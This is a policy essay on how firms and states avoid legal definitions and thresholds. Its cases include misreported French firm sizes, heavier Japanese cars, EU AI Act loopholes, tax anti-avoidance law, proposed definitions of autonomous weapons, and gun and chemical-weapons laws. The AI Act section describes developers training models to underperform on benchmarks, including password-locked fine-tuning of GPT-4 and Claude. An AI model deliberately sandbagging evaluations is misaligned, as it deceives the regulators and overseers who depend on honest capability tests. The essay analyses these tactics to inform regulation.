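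Many of the firms at 49 may not have limited their hiring at all. In *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) found the peak in the sizes employers declare to the tax authorities, but not in researchers' counts from individual social security records. They conclude that a large proportion of employers manipulate the figure, which carries no substantial penalty and can let them ignore the labour law. Garicano and colleagues had doubted that misreporting could explain much of the peak, though they also found a less distinct jump in a second dataset built from records on individual workers.

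If Askenazy and colleagues are right, many firms avoided the threshold just by reporting a lower headcount. An AI rule that relies on developers' own reports of training compute could have the same weakness. IPP's *Do firms under-report their workforce as having 49 employees*, a policy brief on the French findings, calls for more direct monitoring of compliance.

Japanese carmakers had to physically change their cars to get an easier fuel-economy target. Japan's rules set easier targets for heavier cars, and the targets drop in steps. Until the rules changed, a car just below 1,520 kg had a target of 13 km per litre, while one at or above that weight had a target of 10.5. Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, examined every new model sold from 2001 to 2013. They estimated how many models there would have been at each step without the rule by fitting a smooth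 curve to the numbers at other weights. There were 3.75 times as many models as estimated at 1,520 kg, and 8.5 times as many at 2,020 kg.

Ito and Sallee estimate that carmakers made about 10% of models heavier in response to the rule, by 110 kg on average. When the government introduced new steps in 2009, the clusters moved to the new weights, which is strong evidence that the rule caused the clustering.

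The added weight made the cars burn more fuel, although the rule was meant to reduce fuel use. It also made them more dangerous to other people on the road, which Ito and Sallee estimate costs roughly $1 billion a year. Avoidance can therefore make a product worse as well as leave it outside a strict standard. Chip designers and gun makers have also redesigned products to fall outside a legal definition.

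### Avoidance under the EU AI Act

Little comparable evidence exists for AI law, because most AI law is new. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) instead work through the text of the EU AI Act as an adversary would. They look for "avoision", which is conduct that keeps to the letter of a law, defeats its purpose and saves the firm money. They cite estimates that complying with the Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add as much as 17% to development costs. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue, so firms also have good reason to keep to the letter of the Act.

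Yew and colleagues sort avoidance tactics into three tiers by how much of the law a firm escapes. In the first, the firm tries to leave the Act's scope. The Act defines an AI system partly as one that is "machine-based" and works with some degree of autonomy. A system must have both features, so the firm needs to dispute only one. The researchers suggest that it might add a "human veneer", such as an employee who formally makes each decision on the AI's advice, and then argue that the system has no real autonomy. People tend to rely too much on such advice, so the risk might hardly change. A court may reject this argument, because the same definition lists "recommendations" among an AI system's outputs. A firm could also wrap the AI in conventional rule-based software, or keep the system outside Europe and send in only the results of a later, non-AI step.

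Companies have made such moves before. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified organisms, some seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar crops that did not count as genetically modified.

The second tier uses *exemptions*. The Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research and gives partial or full exemptions to some open-source releases. A firm might describe commercial work as research, or release a model under an open licence while withholding the documentation or tools others need to use it. Yew and colleagues compare this with Japan killing about 330 whales in a year under a scientific exemption from whaling limits. Like the exclusions in the Heron example, these exemptions are easy to claim, and they work however broad the main definition is.

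In the third tier, the firm accepts that the Act applies but aims for a *category* with lighter duties. It might present a system for schools as a general-purpose model, because education is a high-risk use. It might choose benchmarks on which its model looks weak, or train the model to do badly on them. Yew and colleagues cite research showing that GPT-4 and Claude can be fine-tuned so that a password controls how well they perform on a test. To stay below a compute threshold, a firm might distil a small model from a large one, or spread training over so many devices that nobody can measure the total. A company that adapts someone else's system might change the system's instructions but not its parameters, to avoid taking on a provider's duties.

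These are hypotheses, which Yew and colleagues support mostly with examples from other fields. They acknowledge that few cases under the Act were on record and that courts might reject some of the arguments. They also note that loopholes sometimes lead to useful innovation. A small model that matches a large one, for example, is valuable even if its developer made it to avoid a rule. Most of their remedies close one specific loophole, so a firm can still look for others. For instance, lawmakers could state that systems with human or software veneers remain in scope, and technical standards could specify how to count compute in decentralised training.

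### General anti-avoidance clauses

Tax law has a broader remedy, the economic substance doctrine, which allows American courts to disregard a transaction that complies with the wording of the tax code but achieves nothing except a lower tax bill. The doctrine grew out of *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), in which the Supreme Court refused to recognise a corporate reorganisation that had no business purpose.

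Courts came to ask whether the transaction changed the taxpayer's economic position, apart from tax, and whether the taxpayer had a purpose other than saving tax. They disagreed about how to join the answers. In *Rice's Toyota World v. Commissioner* (1985), which concerned a car dealer's purchase and lease-back of a used computer, the Fourth Circuit held that a transaction was a sham only if it had neither a business purpose nor economic substance, so a taxpayer could succeed by showing either one. Other courts required both. The Joint Committee on Taxation, a committee of Congress, gave the Sixth Circuit's decision in *Pasternak v. Commissioner* (1993) as an example. Still other courts, including the Third Circuit in *ACM Partnership v. Commissioner* (1998), treated the two questions as factors to weigh together.

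The formulas for avoidance cost apply here too. If either element is enough, a taxpayer can satisfy whichever costs less, perhaps by writing a memorandum about business strategy or building in a small chance of profit. If the law requires both, the taxpayer has to bear the cost of both. Congress required both in 2010, when it added the doctrine to the tax code as section 7701(o). A transaction to which the doctrine is relevant now has economic substance only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's position *and* the taxpayer has a substantial purpose apart from federal income tax. Congress also made the first element harder to satisfy by requiring a taxpayer who relies on expected profit to show that it is substantial compared with the tax benefit.

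Under the 2010 law, courts in effect disregard a transaction if it lacks substance *or* lacks purpose. Under a test that required only one of the two, a Japanese carmaker could defend the extra 110 kg as a real change to the car. If the test required both, the carmaker would also need a reason for the weight other than the fuel-economy target.

Critics usually object that nobody can be sure in advance what such a clause covers. Section 7701(o) does not define "meaningful" or "substantial". It applies only where the doctrine is "relevant", and courts must decide relevance as though Congress had never passed the section. Yet the penalty for a transaction that fails is 20% of the underpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer did not disclose the facts, and a reasonable mistake is no defence. Critics fear that this combination deters legitimate business. Supporters reply that some uncertainty is useful,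 because a taxpayer who knows exactly what the clause covers can design a transaction that falls just outside it.

A similar clause in an AI law would work best against purely formal changes, such as having an employee approve every output unread. It would be less effective against distillation, since a developer can usually say truthfully that a smaller model is cheaper to run. The clause would also bring back some of the case-by-case judgement that entrenched wording rules out, so a developer planning a training run just below a threshold could not tell from the threshold alone whether the law would apply.

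## Definitions of autonomous weapons

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so no arms maker has yet had to redesign a weapon to avoid a treaty's definition. But governments have proposed several definitions, and under some of them, whether a weapon is covered can depend on its software or on whether it has a radio receiver.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The member states then set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). The group works by consensus, so one state can block a text. In 2023, the member states asked it to draft elements of an instrument without deciding in advance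 what kind it would be, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed a "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it repeatedly. The group adopted a final version on 4 September 2026.

### China's five characteristics

In April 2018 China gave the group a paper listing five basic characteristics of LAWS. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) repeats them almost word for word:

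- *Lethality*: the weapon carries enough explosive, or has other means, to kill.
- *Autonomy*: humans neither intervene nor exercise control during the whole of a task.
- *Impossibility of termination*: once the weapon has started, nobody can stop it.
- *Indiscriminate killing* (in 2018, "indiscriminate effect"): it kills and maims whatever the conditions, scenarios and targets.
- *Evolution*: it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities further than people expected.

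In 2018 these were the characteristics of LAWS in general, so a state could argue that a weapon lacking one of them was outside the group's mandate. The 2022 paper leaves the general definition open and uses the list only for "unacceptable" systems. It suggests that states prohibit weapons with "all of the five characteristics", following the example of the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, and regulate "acceptable" ones.

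The list is a conjunctive definition whose characteristics "include but [are] not limited to" the five. Such words usually broaden a definition, but here a sixth characteristic would narrow the ban, because a weapon would need all six to be covered.

The paper also requires acceptable systems to meet every criterion on a list. They must always be under human control, people must be able to suspend them at any time, and they must comply with the basic principles of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Many weapons therefore fit neither category. For example, a weapon that never learns doesn't meet the definition of an unacceptable system, and if nobody can suspend it, it doesn't meet the definition of an acceptable one either.

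In the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), Gerald Mako reads China's paper as leaving any weapon that doesn't meet all five criteria to regulation. That is the natural reading, since China suggests prohibiting only weapons that meet all five. If it had proposed prohibiting every weapon that is not acceptable, the ban's criteria would have been joined by "or".

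### Testing weapons against the list

Israel Aerospace Industries developed the Harpy in the 1980s to attack radars. It is a loitering munition, meaning a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Soldiers load the signals of enemy radars into its memory before launch, and it then searches for a match by itself.

The Harpy meets the lethality criterion because its warhead can kill a radar's crew, although its target is the equipment. It meets the autonomy criterion if the task begins at launch, but not if the task includes loading the radar signals, which humans do. The original model has no data link, so nobody can call it back, although it is built to destroy itself if it finds no target. (A later relative, the Harop, sends video to an operator who can break off the attack.) The Harpy is not indiscriminate in China's sense, because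 it ignores everything except matching signals. It cannot tell whether a radar stands beside a hospital, but that is a narrower failing than killing regardless of target. It also does not learn, which is another of the criteria. Because the Harpy fails these last two criteria, the proposed ban would not cover it.

Other weapons fail more or fewer of the criteria. The US Navy's Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that can detect, track and fire at incoming missiles automatically. A sailor watches it and can switch it off. An anti-personnel mine without a timer kills whoever steps on it, and meets every criterion except evolution. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut in Ukraine in 2024, probably the first time autonomous drones had killed people. Their maker said that AI identified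 the targets and that "everything will be dead" in the area the operators select.

| Weapon | Lethal | No human control | Cannot be stopped | Indiscriminate | Evolves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Harpy | Yes | Yes, after launch | Yes | No | No |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Yes | Disputable | No | No | No |
| Anti-personnel mine without a timer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bakhmut drones | Yes | Apparently | Unknown | Disputable | Unknown |
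| Invented drone with all five | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same drone with an off switch | Yes | Disputable | No | Yes | Yes |

Replacing "all" with "any" would make the definition too broad, because every rifle would meet it by being lethal. A ban on weapons that meet at least four of the five criteria would cover the mine and perhaps the drone with an off switch. Lowering the threshold to three would add the Harpy.

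A mixed rule fits the list better, since the first two characteristics identify the subject and the other three describe dangers. It would cover any weapon that is both lethal and autonomous and is also unstoppable, indiscriminate or evolving. It would cover the Harpy but not the Phalanx. It might also cover many ordinary homing missiles, which nobody can stop after launch, depending on whether choosing the target before firing counts as human control.

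### One change to the design

The hypothetical drone in the table flies without a radio link, attacks every person and vehicle it meets, and rewrites its own targeting software. Its maker could move it outside China's proposed ban by making any one of five changes.

| Characteristic | A change that removes it | What the drone still does |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | A charge too weak to kill | Attacks and may injure anyone |
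| Autonomy | An operator approves the start of each search | Picks its own victims |
| Impossibility of termination | A receiver for a stop command | Kills until someone sends the command |
| Indiscriminate killing | Software that spares marked ambulances | Attacks everyone else |
| Evolution | Software that cannot change after launch | Everything else, as before |

When a definition joins its criteria with "and", a weapon that fails any one of them is not covered, so only the easiest change matters. Here that is probably preventing the software from changing after launch. Commanders may even prefer this, since they seldom want a weapon whose abilities grow in ways they did not expect. The weapon would then fall outside the definition but still pose the other four dangers.

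The off switch is more useful, because a commander who sees the drone approaching a school can stop it, provided that someone is watching and the enemy has not jammed the signal. The switch may also mean that the drone fails both the termination and autonomy criteria, because if a human can end the attack, the drone is arguably not outside human control throughout the task. On that reading, any weapon that meets the autonomy criterion is also impossible to terminate, so the third criterion, impossibility of termination, is redundant. It adds a requirement only if "absence of human intervention" means that nobody does intervene, rather than that nobody can.

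The phrase about the "entire process" is ambiguous in another way. It most naturally means that humans have no control at any point, so a weapon under human control for even one moment would fall outside the definition. It could also mean that humans do not control every part of the process, in which case that weapon would still count as autonomous. The 2022 paper encourages "more specific evaluation criteria" for autonomy and evolution.

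### Britain, the United States and the Red Cross

Other definitions use fewer criteria, but one demanding criterion can exclude as many systems as five ordinary ones. The British Ministry of Defence wrote in its doctrine in 2011, and again in 2017, that an autonomous system can understand "higher-level intent and direction". The system takes appropriate action to bring about a desired state, based on that understanding and its perception of its surroundings. It can choose among courses of action without depending on human oversight, although humans may still oversee it.

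An off switch therefore makes no difference under the British definition, which requires a weapon to have understanding. A Harpy matches radar signals and a Phalanx follows rules about speed and direction, so British doctrine would call both *automated*. When Britain said that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, it ruled out very little. A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that the definition was out of step with those of most other governments. In 2023, a second committee found that the government had no operational definition of autonomous weapons and urged it to adopt one. The criterion of understanding may also be easier to meet now than it was in 2011, since software can turn a plainly worded order into a plan. Few drafters would want a treaty to depend on whether that counts as understanding.

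The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select *and* engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, so it covers the Phalanx. It very probably covers the Harpy too, because the Harpy's operators choose an area and a type of radar, not a particular radar.

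Semi-autonomous weapons are a separate category. They are meant to engage only the individual targets *or* specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, and they include many homing missiles. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the Pentagon's definitions need updating but not replacing.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, uses a similar test. Its 2021 position defines autonomous weapons as those that select *and* apply force to targets without human intervention. A person launches or activates the weapon, which then strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general "target profile", such as the shape of a tank. The person does not choose the particular target or know exactly when or where the weapon will strike. The ICRC has also described some mines as rudimentary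 autonomous weapons.

| Definition | Requirements | Original Harpy | Phalanx in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, unacceptable systems (2022) | All five characteristics | Outside | Outside |
| Britain (2017) | Understands intent *and* chooses its own course of action | Outside | Outside |
| United States (2023) | Selects *and* engages targets without further intervention | Covered | Covered |
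| ICRC (2021) | Selects *and* applies force without human intervention | Covered | Covered |

The definitions in the table have different consequences. China would prohibit the weapons its list covers. The US requires senior officials to review weapons that meet its definition before development and again before use, with some exemptions. The ICRC would prohibit some of the weapons it covers and limit the rest. A government can therefore accept a broad definition and oppose a broad ban without contradicting itself.

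### The ICRC's "or"

The ICRC's two-tier proposal would prohibit autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable and those that target people. For the second group, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) suggests wording with several alternatives. It would cover weapons "designed or used" so that the "presence, proximity or contact" of one or more persons triggers them, or weapons whose target profile otherwise represents people.

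A maker cannot avoid the prohibition by changing only the sensor, because detecting someone nearby has the same result as detecting contact. Nor can an army avoid it by labelling a drone an anti-tank weapon if it uses the drone against soldiers. The prohibition would cover a sentry gun that fires at anyone who enters a fenced zone, even if a guard could switch it off. It would also cover the Bakhmut drones if their software looked for people, but not the Harpy, whose target profile is a radar.

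Under the same paragraph, it would be prohibited "to develop and use" such weapons. The ICRC presumably means to forbid each activity, but a state that bought the weapons abroad could make Mark Pulsifer's argument and say that it had only used them. "To develop or use" would forbid each activity more clearly.

For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC would limit targets to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. These are unlikely to become civilian objects before the strike, whereas a bus that carries soldiers may later carry civilians.

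### The expert group's wording

The group's own definition changed several times, often by one word. A November 2024 draft covered systems that could "identify and/or select, and engage" a target without human intervention. A system therefore had to be able to engage a target and also to identify it, select it, or both. A later draft dropped "identify". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the Chair then put the word back, next to "select and engage".

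The resulting draft of 18 December, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required a system to "identify, select, and engage" a target. Suppose soldiers watch a surveillance video and mark twenty vehicles as hostile, and a munition then picks one of the twenty and strikes it. The munition meets the November 2024 test, but a state could argue that it fails the December 2025 one because the soldiers did the identifying. Requiring all three tasks also rewards the human veneer that Yew and colleagues describe, here an operator who approves every selection without looking.

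The version the group adopted in September 2026 describes "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target". The engagement must be of a kind that causes loss of life and must happen without intervention by a human operator.

According to the Chair, the reference to loss of life does not exclude a weapon just because it is meant for destroying equipment, even though it looks like an extra criterion joined by "and". In a United Nations transcript of the session, he explains that "capable of" governs everything after it, including the manner of engagement, and that neither a system's design purpose nor its primary function matters. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and function and had not adopted them. On this reading, the definition covers the Harpy because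 it can kill a radar crew.

The definition has a limit similar to the American line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. A sub-paragraph distinguishes a set of potential targets from a "specific group of targets". The Chair explained that a specific group is one that the people planning the attack have determined, such as a particular formation, so a system sent against that formation may fall outside the definition. If the planners specify only a class of targets and the system decides which members to attack, the definition still covers the system.

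In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari focuses on the phrase "operating together", which replaced "functionally integrated". The older phrase suggested that a component was part of the weapon system only if the weapon needed it. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, since the battery can fire without it. The Chair said the new phrase meant the same thing, but Sari doubts this. In a network of sensors and weapons, different sensors may find targets at different times, so it is not always possible to say in advance which combination is the weapon system. Some equipment might then need a legal review as part of a weapon merely because it *could* contribute to an attack.

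The December 2025 draft would also prohibit states from using LAWS that by nature cause unnecessary suffering, *or* are inherently indiscriminate, *or* are otherwise incapable of lawful use. An indiscriminate drone with an off switch would fall under this prohibition, but not under China's. The third criterion includes the first two, and the law of war already forbids all three, so the "or" makes the list broad without prohibiting anything new.

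A second provision prohibited using LAWS whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited". Because of the negation, the "and" broadens the prohibition. Commanders who could anticipate a swarm's effects but not limit them would be barred from using it.

The "and/or" in that draft had the opposite effect. Under the draft, states should ensure that people can deactivate a system in good time "and/or" that it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself, so either feature would be enough. The original Harpy, which operators cannot call back after launch, could satisfy the provision through its self-destruct mechanism. With "and", it would also have needed a data link so that people could deactivate it.

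### Why broad definitions worry states with air defences

A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers its last six kilometres in 20 seconds. A crew that needs five seconds to approve each shot could approve only four in that time, too few to stop ten missiles. Navies and air forces therefore have defences with a supervised automatic mode, in which the weapons identify, select and engage targets without waiting for a human decision.

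Defensive weapons can also kill. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Iraqi border, killing both crew members, after the system misclassified the aircraft as a missile. On the Chair's reading, the definition still covers such a weapon even though its purpose is defensive. A purpose test would have let a state argue that a gun built to stop missiles was not a lethal autonomous weapon, but it would also have let the maker of an attack drone call its product defensive.

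If a treaty prohibited everything the September definition covers, a state with a Phalanx would have to switch off its automatic mode or stay out of the treaty. Even a state that expects the treaty only to regulate these weapons may fear that a later conference will ban them.

The United States deals with the problem by exempting certain supervised weapons from the special review in its directive. These weapons defend crewed ships or bases from sudden or massed attacks by targeting equipment, not people. They still count as autonomous weapons under the directive, and its other requirements apply to them. The ICRC's proposal would also allow most such defences, because an incoming missile is a military objective by nature and its profile does not represent a person.

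The December 2025 draft allowed for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems" without naming any. At the September session, Turkey recorded its understanding that the text does not rule out autonomous functions within limits a human has authorised beforehand, including for self-protection.

### A narrow ban or a broad one

Mako argues that China's definition of autonomous weapons is remarkably narrow and excludes many kinds of emerging weapons, many of them being developed in China. Using some of these weapons could still violate the law of war, for instance if they fail to distinguish civilians from soldiers in a crowded street. He adds that responsibility is harder to assign when a weapon has substantial autonomy but some human involvement.

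The logic of the list supports the critics. Every weapon with all five characteristics is indiscriminate, and the law already forbids the use of inherently indiscriminate weapons. The other four criteria can only narrow that group. A protocol might still add something, such as a ban on developing or possessing these weapons, but it would cover only the indiscriminate weapons that also evolve and that nobody can stop.

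In defence of a narrow ban, China points out that an attack has several stages, from observation to action, and that autonomy in some of them need not make it indiscriminate. General prohibitions could therefore weaken legitimate defence and impede peaceful uses of the technology. The CCW also works by consensus, and states may more readily accept a ban on weapons none of them wants than a ban on weapons they own. A treaty that outlawed the extreme case early would at least establish the principle of a ban, and the second tier could cover the rest.

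The second tier in China's paper is weak, however. It calls for human-machine interaction, training and "tiered and categorized regulation", but lets each country choose its own measures. Argentina, the Philippines and twelve other signatories proposed a stronger two-tier plan in 2023. As Mako describes it, a new protocol would have prohibited LAWS that cannot comply with the law of war and imposed strict human oversight on the rest.

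Even a narrow ban may not win agreement. China's list has been available since 2018 but has not led to a protocol. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* includes a record of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, at which Russia said that it saw no convincing argument for any additional restrictions or prohibitions. If states oppose binding rules of any kind, a narrower definition would cover fewer weapons and might not win their support. China's support for a treaty depends on states first agreeing on definitions and scope. In November 2025, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution urging progress, with 156 states in favour, China abstaining, and the United States and Russia against.

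### The November 2026 Review Conference

Supporters of a treaty were not satisfied with the September text, but they hoped the CCW's Seventh Review Conference would turn it into a mandate to negotiate. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, and the ICRC had already objected that the July draft lacked a ban on targeting people and no longer limited targets to military objectives by nature. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) nevertheless called the adopted text a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

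The conference ended in Geneva on Saturday 21 November without that mandate. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the wording changed on the last night. A proposed "framework protocol" became a "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that the parties would presume to be a protocol, and then one with binding and non-binding "elements". Under the draft at about two in the morning, states were to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

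The expert group will now draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it a binding protocol. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from major military powers, including the United States, which preferred voluntary norms, and Russia, which held that existing law is enough. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the compromise a "significant step forward", while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

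The definition could still change. Turkey, for one, accepted it in September only as a description that does not bind future talks, so the expert group may have to argue again over "capable of", "operating together" and the treatment of air defences.

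## Feature counts, purposes and exclusions in older weapons laws

The definitions of autonomous weapons are still proposals, but governments have applied legal definitions to guns, chemical weapons and cluster munitions for years, long enough for makers to respond. Three of those definitions have forms that are rare in AI law. The one for guns counted features, the one for chemical weapons depends on what a chemical is for, and the one for cluster munitions exempts only weapons that meet all five conditions.

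### Two features out of five

In September 1994 the US Congress banned the manufacture, transfer and possession of "semiautomatic assault weapons" for ten years. A semiautomatic gun fires one bullet for each squeeze of the trigger and reloads itself. The repealed definition, which survives in a note in United States Code Annotated's *18 U.S.C.A. § 921*, covered a list of named guns, including the Colt AR-15 rifle and the Intratec TEC-9 pistol, and "copies or duplicates" of them. It also covered any semiautomatic rifle that could take a detachable magazine and had at least two of these features:

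- a folding or telescoping stock
- a pistol grip that protrudes conspicuously beneath the action
- a bayonet mount
- a flash suppressor, or a barrel threaded to take one
- a grenade launcher

Pistols and shotguns had their own lists, also with a threshold of two. The law covered a rifle if it met both the k-of-n rule and the magazine criterion, or if it was on the list of names.

An AR-15 with a pistol grip, a bayonet mount and a flash suppressor had three of the features, so Colt needed to remove two. Its Match Target H-Bar rifle kept only the grip. *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (Koper, Woods and Roth, 2004), a study funded by the Justice Department, found hardly any other difference between the two guns. The Match Target still accepted large magazines made for the army's M-16. Intratec removed the threaded barrel and the barrel shroud from the TEC-9 and sold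 the result as the AB-10, short for "after ban".

The list of names might have covered both guns, but federal officials applied "copies or duplicates" mainly to exact copies. A draft of the law had also banned "substantial substitutes", but legislators dropped the phrase while trying to broaden support. Officials did close some routes around the law. ATF, the federal firearms agency, decided that a stock with a thumb hole still counted as a pistol grip. But the Violence Policy Center, which campaigns for gun control, counted more than 40 companies marketing "post-ban" guns. Some had only replaced the flash suppressor with a muzzle brake, which looks almost identical.

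### What happened to sales and crime

Koper and his co-authors compared output before and after the ban. Their figures for assault rifles and assault pistols include the legal versions that replaced them.

| Change in US production | AR-15-type rifles | All rifles | Assault pistols | All handguns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–91 to 1993–94 | +81% | +22% | +69% | +47% |
| 1993–94 to 1996–97 | −51% | +8% | −80% | −47% |
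| 1996–97 to 1999–2000 | +156% | +18% | −35% | −10% |

Makers raised output before the ban, partly because guns they had already made would stay legal. Production of both the rifles and the pistols then collapsed, but only the rifles recovered, and companies made more of them in 1999 than in 1994. Intratec went out of business after 1999. Koper and colleagues infer that rifle buyers readily accepted guns without the military features, while pistol buyers were less willing to. Falling crime had also reduced demand for handguns, so the ban explains only part of the pistols' decline. Even so, the same two-feature threshold seems to have taken away much of Intratec's market but little of Colt's, because their customers valued the missing features differently.

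Criminal use followed a similar pattern. In six cities, the share of gun crimes that involved assault weapons fell by between 17% and 72% after the ban. Most of the decline was in assault pistols, and the use of assault rifles did not clearly decline. Assault weapons had accounted for only about 2% of gun crimes before the ban, or 8% on the highest estimates, so even a complete ban on them could not have changed total gun crime much.

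A separate part of the law banned magazines that hold more than ten rounds. Before the ban, guns with such magazines made up 14% to 26% of the guns used in crime, and in the four cities with data their use held steady or rose until at least the late 1990s. Koper and colleagues attribute this mostly to the exemption for existing magazines. Americans already owned about 25 million guns with large magazines, and importers brought in another 4.7 million exempt magazines between 1995 and 2000. The researchers could not credit the ban with any of the fall in gun violence, and predicted that renewing it would have effects that were "small at best". Congress let the ban expire in 2004.

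The exemption would have weakened any definition, so these results do not isolate the effect of counting features. The redesigned rifles are better evidence, and they support the main objection to the 1994 list, that most of its features have little to do with how a gun operates. Supporters of the ban replied that pistol grips and barrel shrouds help a shooter keep control during rapid fire. Even if they do, a simple count measured the danger crudely, since a bayonet mount counted for as much as a grenade launcher, and a rifle with either one as its only listed feature was not banned. Many opponents objected to any such ban. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiautomatic Assault Weapons Ban* (2004), they saw it as part of a gradual intrusion on the right to own firearms.

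### When one feature is enough

Lowering the threshold from two features to one would have covered both the Match Target and the AB-10. Federal officials had applied a one-feature test to imports since 1989, barring any foreign semiautomatic rifle with at least one of several military features because it did not count as a sporting gun. Suppliers responded with rifles that had none of the features but could still take the large magazines made for weapons such as the AK-47. Imports of these rifles rose from 19,147 in 1991 to 191,341 in 1993, then fell when the United States stopped importing guns from China. In 1998 the Clinton administration made the ability to take these large magazines a disqualifying feature too, which barred another 58 models.

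California applied a one-feature test from 2000, alongside its list of named guns. New York lowered its threshold from two features to one in 2013. The Violence Policy Center quotes a campaigner as saying that gun advertisements now carried the warning "not for sale in California", which suggests that California's test was stricter in practice.

Gunmakers found two ways around the state tests. One was to sell "featureless" rifles, which had the same firing mechanism but a fixed stock and a fin-shaped grip. The other was specific to California, where a single listed feature brought a rifle under the law only if its magazine was detachable. Under a state regulation, a magazine was not detachable if removing it required a tool, and a bullet counted as a tool. Makers therefore fitted a "bullet button", a recessed catch that could be pressed with the tip of a cartridge, and kept the pistol grip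 and folding stock. California closed this route with laws passed in 2016, under which a magazine counts as fixed only if the owner has to take the gun's action apart to remove it.

Among rules that require a minimum number of features from a list, a rule that requires only one is the hardest to avoid. But a product can still fall outside the rule by failing another criterion joined to the feature test with "and", and the test does not capture a danger that is missing from the list.

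### Any poison, unless the purpose is permitted

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, starts from a much broader category. Article II defines a toxic chemical as any chemical whose action on life processes can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals. Toxic chemicals and their precursors, the substances that react to form them, are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". The exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

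The permitted purposes are:

- peaceful ones, such as industry, farming, research and medicine
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military uses that do not depend on a chemical's toxicity as a method of warfare
- law enforcement, including riot control

An owner must satisfy both parts of the exception, so a prohibited purpose *or* an implausible quantity is enough to make a chemical a weapon. A waterworks can keep tonnes of chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but a single cylinder is a chemical weapon if an air force intends to drop it on a town. Investigators found that Syria's air force did this at Saraqib in 2018.

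A weapons maker cannot escape this definition by altering the molecule, because the new one is still covered if it is toxic and meant for killing. The maker can only abandon the weapon or lie about it.

Article II also covers munitions and equipment specifically designed for using such chemicals, and it applies to all of them "together or separately". An empty shell designed to release nerve agent is therefore a chemical weapon by itself. That phrase prevents the kind of dispute over a joined list that reached the Supreme Court in Mark Pulsifer's case.

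### What the lists of chemicals missed

The Convention also has three lists, called schedules, of chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. A chemical does not have to be on a schedule to count as a weapon. For example, Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents in the 1970s and 1980s. When attackers used one against Sergei and Yulia Skripal in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, it was not on any schedule. It was still a chemical weapon because it was toxic and the attackers meant it to kill.

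The gap in the schedules affected detection. A state that made a few grams of Novichok did not have to declare it as a Schedule 1 chemical or observe the limits for that schedule, which are the strictest. The Convention's definition of a production facility partly closed this gap for factories. It covers plants that make Schedule 1 chemicals *or* any other chemical that could serve as a weapon and has no permitted use above one tonne a year. But it excludes plants that can make less than one tonne of such an unlisted chemical, so it would have covered a Novichok factory but not a laboratory.

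In November 2019 the treaty's members added Novichok agents to Schedule 1, the first time they had extended the schedules. The change took effect in June 2020. Two months later someone poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny. The laboratories that tested his blood for the OPCW found a nerve agent similar in structure to the newly listed ones. This agent was not on the list, but the purpose test still covered it.

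Critics of purpose tests usually object that nobody can inspect an intention. A government that holds a nerve agent can say that it is testing gas masks, and protective research is a permitted purpose. The condition on types and quantities partly addresses this, since no programme for testing masks needs 500 tonnes. It works much less well for an agent as potent as Novichok, because a legitimate laboratory could plausibly hold the amount that the Salisbury attackers carried in a perfume bottle. The condition would be even weaker for AI, because a developer needs only one copy of a model, whether to defend computer networks or to attack them.

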